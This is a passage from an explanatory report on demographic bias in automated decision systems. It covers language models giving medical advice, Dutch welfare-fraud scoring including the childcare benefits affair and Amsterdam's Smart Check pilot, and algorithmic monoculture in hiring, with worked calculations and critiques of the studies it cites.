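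The second judgement is debatable, since the recommendation was the same and the answer about the White patient also advised the doctor to check for past substance abuse. But the answer about the Hispanic patient gave less practical help with dosing. As with Gemma's summaries, the danger comes from what the answer left out to make room for other content.

In another part of the study, 100 questions contained a prejudice. One asked whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate pain better. The doctors found bias in 33% of their ratings of the answers, usually because GPT-4o had not challenged the premise. When asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to a specialist, given that pain is natural in old age, it correctly recommended a referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing. Akhras and colleagues ran these tests in July 2024, so the results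 are for a model that was two years old when the paper came out.

### Small effects and null results

Newer models seem to show smaller differences, at least when the label is only race or sex. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied the patient's stated race and sex. All three models changed some recommendations, but the largest effect on any graded scale was less than 6% of one step, which is like moving fewer than six patients in 100 by one step. The pattern depended on the model. Claude rated the outlook slightly worse for Black patients than for White patients with the same X-ray, and slightly better for Asian patients.

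*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) measured whether the diagnosis was right, so its results don't depend on whether more treatment is better. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases with eight combinations of race and sex. Ten differences between groups were significant with a basic prompt, but none were significant when the prompt told the models to reason step by step.

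The paper describes Black patients as disproportionately affected because accuracy was lower for them in four of ten significant results. If each of the four racial groups were equally likely to have the lower accuracy, we would expect any one group to have it in two or three of the ten results, and in four or more about one time in five. The improvement from step-by-step reasoning is more useful to a hospital than this finding, although a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the models treated every group alike.

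Other studies have found no significant differences, including Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which covered emergency triage. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 found bias, including 10 of the 11 that looked at race or ethnicity. The review's table doesn't support the figure of 10 out of 11. It lists two of those 11 studies as finding no significant racial bias, one in GPT-3.5's writing about health care and one in GPT-4's diagnoses. A third found no racial difference in GPT-4's diagnoses, but found that the model recommended urgent care more often for older people.

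According to the review, journals publish null results less often, so even a correct count would probably overstate how common bias is. The review also combines very different models and tasks, including old models that could only classify text. A hospital would learn more from testing its own model on its own task.

Bias can be large in one medical task and barely detectable in another. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) had two models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, invent 36,000 patients with 18 medical conditions, and compared them with American statistics. o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44%, and DeepSeek-R1 by a median of 31%. A medical student who learned from these cases might suspect a disease too readily in Black patients and overlook it in others. By contrast, Black characters were scarce in the 2023 story collection.

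### What happens to patients

None of these studies followed real patients after a language model had influenced their care. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* calls the 2025 results a snapshot and says the researchers planned to try models in hospitals next. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested a product already available to the public, but it used written scenarios, so it also measured advice rather than patient outcomes.

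Expert ratings would help show whether differences in wording affect care. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025), a simulation study of nursing care generated by language models, looks for bias in both the content and the quality of the care. Experts could also judge the quality of Gemma's summaries, including whether a nurse or social worker relying on them would miss anything important.

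Only a trial in a working service could measure the effect on care itself. A council could give summaries to randomly chosen teams and have independent assessors record every client's needs without seeing the summaries. If women with the same needs as men received fewer hours of care only in the teams with summaries, the tool would be the likely cause. The trial might also show that the tool makes care more equal. Women already wait longer than men for a diagnosis of heart disease, so a model that described both in the same terms could reduce a gap that people had created.

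## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities used two systems to check real people's benefit claims, and the first contributed to a national disaster. In the audits of hiring and medical advice, nobody lost a job or missed a scan, because no employer or hospital acted on the results. Neither Dutch system was a language model. Each used facts about a claimant, such as income, to calculate a score for how likely the claim was to be wrong. Officials then investigated the claims with high scores.

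### The childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who use private daycare can claim the cost back from the state, depending on their income. The tax authority runs the scheme, and in 2013 it began scoring claims with a program called the risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning that it adjusted its own calculations as new cases came in. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores. The authority also acknowledged that low incomes had raised the score since at least March 2016, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021).

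If the model selected a family, the authority suspended their benefits and a civil servant investigated. The civil servant couldn't see which facts had produced the score, so couldn't tell that nationality was one of them.

The consequences for parents depended on the rules rather than the score. The authority could treat a parent as a fraudster and demand a large sum back at once over a missing signature on a daycare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. It also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

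Some of the debts ran to six figures, as OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts. Families lost their homes, couples separated and some parents died by suicide. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Most of these parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

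The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports. The country's privacy watchdog found that officials had broken the law by keeping data on the nationalities of 1.4 million people. Officials have conceded that institutional racism played a major role, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

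Unequal checking does harm even if both groups make mistakes equally often. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 parents, and 5% of the parents in each have made a mistake. The authority checks 100 parents from one group and 200 from the other, chosen at random:

100 × 0.05 = 5 mistakes found

200 × 0.05 = 10 mistakes found

Twice as many families in the second group as in the first now face repayment. If the authority counts every unchecked claim as correct, its records will show an error rate of 0.5% in the first group and 1% in the second. A model trained on those records would rate the second group as riskier, and the next round of checks would focus on that group even more.

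It is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused. Amnesty International doesn't attribute all the harm to discrimination or to the algorithm. A parent whom the model wrongly selected would have received an unpleasant letter and perhaps a small correction if the rules had been milder. If the authority had kept the same rules but checked parents at random, it would still have ruined families, but fewer of them would have been foreign.

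### Compensation

In January 2021, the government announced a fixed sum for each victim. Amnesty International objected that this ignored individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination. By mid-2026, officials had nearly finished assessing individual parents, according to a progress letter to parliament (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Payments for further damage are slower. One foundation handles about 300 of these claims a month and would need to handle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

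The number of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026, the newspaper *NRC* reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. *NRC* based its report on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the ministry replied that nobody could give a sound figure without reassessing every file, and it does not plan to ask for the money back. If *NRC* is right, these payments also delayed help for people the state had wronged. The dispute doesn't affect the finding about foreign descent, because the institute studied applications, not compensation claims.

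Some of the affected parents also had children taken into care. The government had promised to review all these children's files but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). EenVandaag interviewed a family whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by one parent's children. The ruling covers only those children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Three members of parliament have since questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

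### Smart Check's inputs and training data

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers read each application for social assistance and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworkers' screening so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to spare applicants debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

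The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which works out a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up, so that staff can see what raised a score. Suppose previous benefits add 0.5, the number of addresses adds 0.3, assets subtract 0.4 and everything else cancels out. The total is 0.4, and a standard formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

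1 / (1 + *e*^−0.4) ≈ 0.60

The cutoff was 0.56, so this applicant would go to an investigator.

Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Officials had judged which cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could learn to do the same. The training data also overrepresented cases labelled "investigation worthy". These made up more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

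### Four ways to measure a wrongful flag

Before launch, the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Whether a model looks biased depends on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

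| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harder on Dutch ones. The reason is that the two groups had different rates of "investigation-worthy" applications in the data. These rates follow from the table. Among Dutch applicants, the share with nothing to investigate was:

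0.137 / 0.259 ≈ 0.53

The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 0.40. So officials had judged 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, and prejudice could explain some of that difference.

The city chose the second measure, because it wanted each group to carry an equal share of needless investigations. That choice has a cost. Suppose the city had got the figure to 15% for both groups while the model still caught as many real cases as before, which was 20.9% of Dutch applicants and 35.4% of non-Dutch ones. The share of flags that were wrong would then be:

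Dutch: 15 / (15 + 20.9) ≈ 42%

Non-Dutch: 15 / (15 + 35.4) ≈ 30%

The gap on the last measure would grow from about 6 points to 12. Something similar happened when the city corrected the model. Lighthouse Reports calls this trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates it. If the true rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure at once, but improving one measure doesn't always worsen another.

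### The reweighting

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had been worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. It did the reverse for cases that had not been worth investigating.

A common version of this method divides the number of cases one would expect if nationality made no difference by the actual number. Suppose the files include 100 people from each group, with 60 non-Western and 40 Western cases worth investigating. With no difference there would be 50 in each:

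non-Western: 50 / 60 ≈ 0.83

Western: 50 / 40 = 1.25

Weighting 60 cases at 0.83 each and 40 cases at 1.25 each gives both sets a total weight of about 50, so the model no longer learns that one group is riskier.

In tests, the model became about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, which the city hadn't checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of groups such as migrant women.

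The city also ran the same bias test on its own staff, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern.

### What the live pilot showed

From spring to late summer 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

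The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. A model trained on files in which half the cases are suspicious will overestimate how many ordinary applicants are suspicious, and the city could have raised the cutoff to compensate. Nobody has given as good an explanation for the reversal. The reweighting may have overcorrected, since weights that balance old files don't guarantee balance among new applicants.

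The reversal could also be partly chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, a gap of at least 22% would occur by chance only about one time in thirty.

The city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam describes Smart Check as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. On accuracy, the journalists' less favourable account is more convincing because they published their data and code, while the overview gives no figures. But privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some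 of its own earlier results. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, which affects any comparison between the model and staff.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

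The decision returned the work to caseworkers whose bias the city had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, lists the existing safeguards: a second person checks each decision, staff can take a course on prejudice, and forms don't ask about religion or origin. These safeguards are sensible, but none would show whether staff still investigate too many women.

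### The objection to scoring people on benefits at all

The city had asked for the views of its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment for three main reasons. It argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

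The developers acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables. They took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, but the scoring went ahead. On democratic control, Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, said that the city told the council about the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work.

Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, said that the model only gave advice. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate and a third would decide. The entry also argued that a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, and said there was "too much emotion in that group". Fear was a reasonable response to what had happened to families in the childcare affair, and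 it doesn't make the council's arguments wrong.

The Participation Council made two kinds of complaint. The first was that the model might make more mistakes about some applicants than others, which better data or weights could in principle fix. The second was that asking for help should not lead the city to score people for suspicion, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly balanced model. Every number in the table above compares one group of benefit applicants with another. People who never need social assistance aren't in the data and never risk a home visit because of a score.

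The council's figure of 3% gives this complaint some force. If 3 in 100 applicants commit fraud and the city investigates 7 in 100, then at least 4 of those 7 are not fraudsters, however good the selection:

(7 − 3) / 7 ≈ 57%

The city could answer that investigators also find honest mistakes, which may otherwise leave people in debt. It could also point out that some checking is unavoidable, and that until 2007 it visited every applicant's home. A model that selected fewer people for checks would then be an improvement, but in the pilot Smart Check selected more people.

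More safeguards might not win over the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that caseworkers discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the constant demand for paperwork instead.

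De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but don't apply. Amsterdam now has a tool that comes a little closer to this. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used it since July 2025 to identify which requests for municipal tax relief qualify, and an employee makes the final decision. The tool still scores people with low incomes and helps only those who apply. But a high score brings someone closer to getting relief, and a mistake is more likely to delay that relief than to lead to an accusation.

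### Language models in benefits offices

Some benefits agencies have begun to use AI that reads text. *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to read claimants' letters and flag those from people who might need urgent help. In the United States, Nevada made a deal with Google in 2024 for a system that would read transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals and recommend rulings for a human referee to review.

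There is little public evidence of how either system affects claimants. Their risks differ from Smart Check's. If a tool overlooks a desperate letter, the person who wrote it will probably never find out why nobody answered, so complaints won't reveal the problem. An appeal transcript preserves the way a claimant speaks, and the tests on African American English suggest that this could influence a recommendation. Nevada could check by giving the system the same testimony in two dialects. It would also need to count how often referees overrule the recommendations, because a difference in the text matters to a claimant only if it changes what the official does. The same is true of the summaries that English social workers read.

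## When many employers use similar models

Anyone who needs social assistance in Amsterdam has to deal with the city, but a job applicant can go to another employer. If one firm wrongly rejects her, she loses only that job. Being able to apply elsewhere protects her less if the next firm uses a model that makes the same mistake.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. Later studies also apply the term to similar models whose errors tend to coincide.

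### Shared errors and scattered errors

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the share of applicants whom all ten reject is:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

If ten employers each independently reject half of the same group of applicants, about 0.1% of applicants are rejected by all ten. If the employers all use one identical model, they reject the same half, so the share rises to 50%. Rejection by every employer, or by every model, is called systemic exclusion. With 1,000 applicants, the employers send 5,000 rejections in both cases. Independent employers spread them over nearly everyone, while employers with a shared model send all 5,000 to the same 500 people.

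Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Even without a shared tool, they would probably reject some of the same applicants, because some people are a poor fit for every job.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a model can leave employers worse off, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement. They consider two firms that hire in random order, one person each, from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that a vendor sells to both.

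For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's does so 60% of the time. If the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, the average value of the person a firm hires is:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the vendor's |
|---|---:|---:|
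| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The vendor's ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does. But if both buy it, they average 1.236, compared with 1.241 if neither does. This is because the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list instead of getting a second opinion.

The loss in this example is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can get in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare by the quality of the people hired, which leaves out what happens to the people who aren't hired.

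### Discrimination by a minority of employers

Human employers vary widely in how much they discriminate. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, 23 of the 108 companies clearly discriminated, and they accounted for about 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that workers in such a market can partly avoid prejudice by going to other employers. Regulators can also focus on the worst companies.

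If all 108 companies adopted one model with a racial bias, applicants would face that bias at every one. The bias could be smaller than the current average and still be harder to escape. However, Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, so centralised hiring isn't always worse.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used the data from this experiment to check whether companies tended to reject the same applicants. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was about what it would have been if the companies had decided independently. But the applicants were fictitious, with résumés designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so human employers probably agree about them more often than this result suggests.

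### How similar are different language models?

Buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee independent decisions. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied whether models with shared components, such as training data, tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people. They tested various machine-learning systems and did not focus on language models, but most language models train on some of the same public web text.

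Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set of results, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

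Random guessing is a low bar, since a tempting wrong answer will attract many models for the same reason that it attracts people. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, and on which models and questions one compares. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of true-or-false questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the answers:

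0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right. They would then agree on 76% of the answers, even if their errors on the hard questions were independent:

(1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.76

An observed agreement of 76% would look excessive by the first baseline and normal by the second.

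Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, the share of applicants without an interview would be:

0.75^20 ≈ 0.003

When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all the firms. That share would be 75% if every firm used the same model. Mixing models therefore helped a great deal, but it still shut out over 60 times as many people as independent decisions would. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job.

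### Ten models before and after post-training

*Monocultural Biases*, by Matthew Bone, Fabian Stephany and Maria del Rio-Chanona, tested whether this kind of exclusion affects some groups more than others. The researchers used the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. Each prompt contained a job advertisement and two candidates, and the model chose one to interview. The job titles, skills and degrees came from real advertisements and career profiles in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree.

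The researchers wrote ten prompts for each occupation and gave one of the two candidates eight identities in turn. A name suggested a Black or White man or woman, and a graduation date implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model saw every version 20 times, with the candidate listed first in half of them:

76 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 choices per model version

A candidate's callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose that candidate. Base models chose older candidates 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training added 3.6 points to this penalty, bringing it to 5.7. The penalty grew in eight of the ten models, and all ten post-trained versions penalised older candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Among the human employers studied by Kline and colleagues, being over 40 reduced the contact rate by 0.6 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable,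 because employers contacted about a quarter of applicants while the models had to choose one of two.

The researchers could also test versions of Olmo 3 from partway through post-training. The age penalty grew during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. The same step most improved how well the model matched candidates' qualifications to the job, so removing it would not be an attractive remedy.

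*Monocultural Biases* counts a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 1.1% of candidates. The actual rates were much higher:

| Candidates | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded of the eight groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
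| Most excluded of the eight groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |

After post-training, the average exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The difference between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, so the paper concludes that post-training made exclusion more unequal. In relative terms, however, the inequality shrank. The most excluded group was 2.9 times as likely to be shut out as the least excluded group before post-training, and 1.8 times as likely after it.

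### Shared bias or shared skill?

Models could agree on candidates because those candidates are well or poorly qualified, or because the models share a bias. The researchers used the eight identities to separate these explanations. To measure agreement about the candidates' merits, they averaged each candidate's callback rate over all eight identities, so that race, gender and age cancelled out. They then checked whether pairs of models gave high averages to the same candidates.

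The study measured shared bias by calculating how much each model's callback rate changed when the candidate was no longer a young White man, then checking whether pairs of models showed the same pattern of changes. Suppose one model calls back a candidate 70% of the time when he is presented as a young White man and 60% of the time when he is presented as an older one, while another model's rate falls from 80% to 65%. Both models call him back most of the time, which is shared judgement, and both call him back less often when he is older, which is shared bias.

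Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' judgements by 0.377 and between their biases by 0.092. Most of the overall rise in exclusion therefore came from agreement unrelated to candidates' identities. The candidates' qualifications were the same in every group, so the differences between groups must come from bias.

The models' shared judgement can't all be credited to skill. The study's measures of how well a candidate's job titles, skills and degree fitted the job explained 16.5% of the variation in post-trained models' callback rates, up from 9.3% for base models. Two models that both overrated graduates of the same university would also count as sharing judgement.

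The level of exclusion also depends heavily on the test. All ten models compared the candidate with the same rival, so one strong rival could lead all of them to reject a good candidate. When the models instead rated candidates one at a time from 1 to 10, the groups' exclusion rates ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% for base models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. Post-training increased the age penalty in both tests, so that finding is more reliable than the 17.3% figure.

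### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real hiring concerns pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. Its models were not language models. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

The records are a good test of whether using different data removes the correlation between employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 of the client's own employees had played the games. The employers therefore used the same vendor but usually different models, although 42 models served more than one company.

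The different data didn't make the decisions independent. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%:

0.418^4 ≈ 0.03

Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which was also more than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one poor set of results could count against someone at several companies.

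None of this excluded applicants from the whole market. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, each person received recommendations from at least 52. Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated people who applied only to jobs that similar applicants had tried. These simulated applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. Most of the real applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, so the same vendor screened relatively few of them repeatedly.

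Racial gaps also varied among employers that shared a vendor. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. As with human employers, a minority of positions accounted for the most serious disparities.

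### How concentrated is the market?

According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used algorithms from the screening vendor HireVue by May 2023. This figure doesn't show how many jobs the algorithms cover or whether the companies share a model. Language models could lead more employers to share one, because a vendor can build products for many clients on a single general-purpose model without training it on data about each client's employees.

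Differences in prompts could reduce the overlap again. In earlier tests, a company's careers page or the wording of an advertisement changed the size of a model's bias and sometimes its direction. If each employer's prompt changed the bias differently, the biases would vary across the market. Neither Kim and colleagues nor *Monocultural Biases* tested this, because both gave all their simulated employers the same instructions. A more realistic study would screen the same applicants with the prompts, advertisements and cutoffs of 50 real employers, and count how many applicants all 50 rejected.

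### Is arbitrary exclusion unfair?

A shared model could treat every race, sex and age group equally and still reject the same individuals at every employer that uses it. Creel and Hellman (2022) ask what would be wrong with that in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision maker's aims, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces.

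Machine learning can produce such rules by accident. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to recognise pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. Similarly, if the few graduates of one college in a hiring model's training data happened to be bad employees, the model might reject everyone from that college.

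Creel and Hellman argue that one arbitrary rejection does not wrong the applicant, because employers have no general duty to choose wisely and even a lottery can be fair. But when many employers use the same arbitrary rule, the people it rejects lose access to a large part of the job market. This exclusion is objectionable under many moral theories, whether they focus on freedom, the worst off or social hierarchy, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even help the employers. Creel and Hellman think that very severe exclusion may be unjustified even when the rule is accurate and does help them.

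One possible real case is Kyle Behm, whom the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote about in 2016. Employers repeatedly rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan mention his story in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), but the general argument does not persuade them.

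They reply that sharing a model doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply to ten firms with one job each, ninety will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a model. Even if all the firms rank the applicants identically, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. If each firm interviews half the applicants, a shared model gives 50 people ten interviews each and the rest none, while independent models give almost everyone about five.

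Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared model is generally worse for marginalised groups. With separate rankings, someone can come second on every list and still get no job, because each firm prefers a different person. If we know nothing about the rankings, any given group is as likely to be left out under one system as under the other. A single model may also be easier to check for bias.

Simulations by Kim and colleagues give this reply some support. With one shared model, the people who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because they tended to have several offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which would benefit people with little time or money for applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but increased it about sevenfold when firms' preferences were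 random.

Hedden and Raghavan have a good answer to the claim that shared models cause unemployment, but they are less convincing about people whom the same model rejects year after year. They expect a decent model to change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications. But the college on someone's résumé stays the same, and a person who can't get a job doesn't gain experience.

Their argument about groups also depends on what we know about the models, as they acknowledge. All ten post-trained models in *Monocultural Biases* penalised older candidates. Using a greater variety of models wouldn't solve this, because models that share an age bias will disadvantage older people at every firm. Developers would have to correct the bias itself. Variety is a better remedy for errors peculiar to one model, such as marking down graduates of one college for no good reason.

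### Adding chance to the decision

Creel and Hellman want governments to stop any one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but they warn that different vendors' models may still reject the same people if they are trained on similar data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can misclassify the same person, and aims to select models whose errors complement each other.

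Creel and Hellman also propose adding some randomness. Suppose ten employers share a model that rejects half of all applicants, but each employer passes a random tenth of those rejections to a recruiter anyway. The share of applicants whom no recruiter considers would be:

0.5 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.17

Exclusion would fall from 50% to 17%, and each employer's recruiters would read only five more applications per hundred.

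Hedden and Raghavan support something similar for a different reason. They think the strongest objection to monoculture is that a shared system may never learn about people it always passes over. If the first few recruiters ignore a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may rank it lower, so fewer recruiters see it and no one discovers the mistake. They cite a study by Li and colleagues (2026), based on a large company's hiring data, in which an algorithm that gave a boost to candidates whose quality was uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that always picked the apparent best. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this approach will suit the firms that use such systems, because a firm that hires an unproven candidate bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to whoever hires next.

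## The Workday lawsuit and the law on automated hiring

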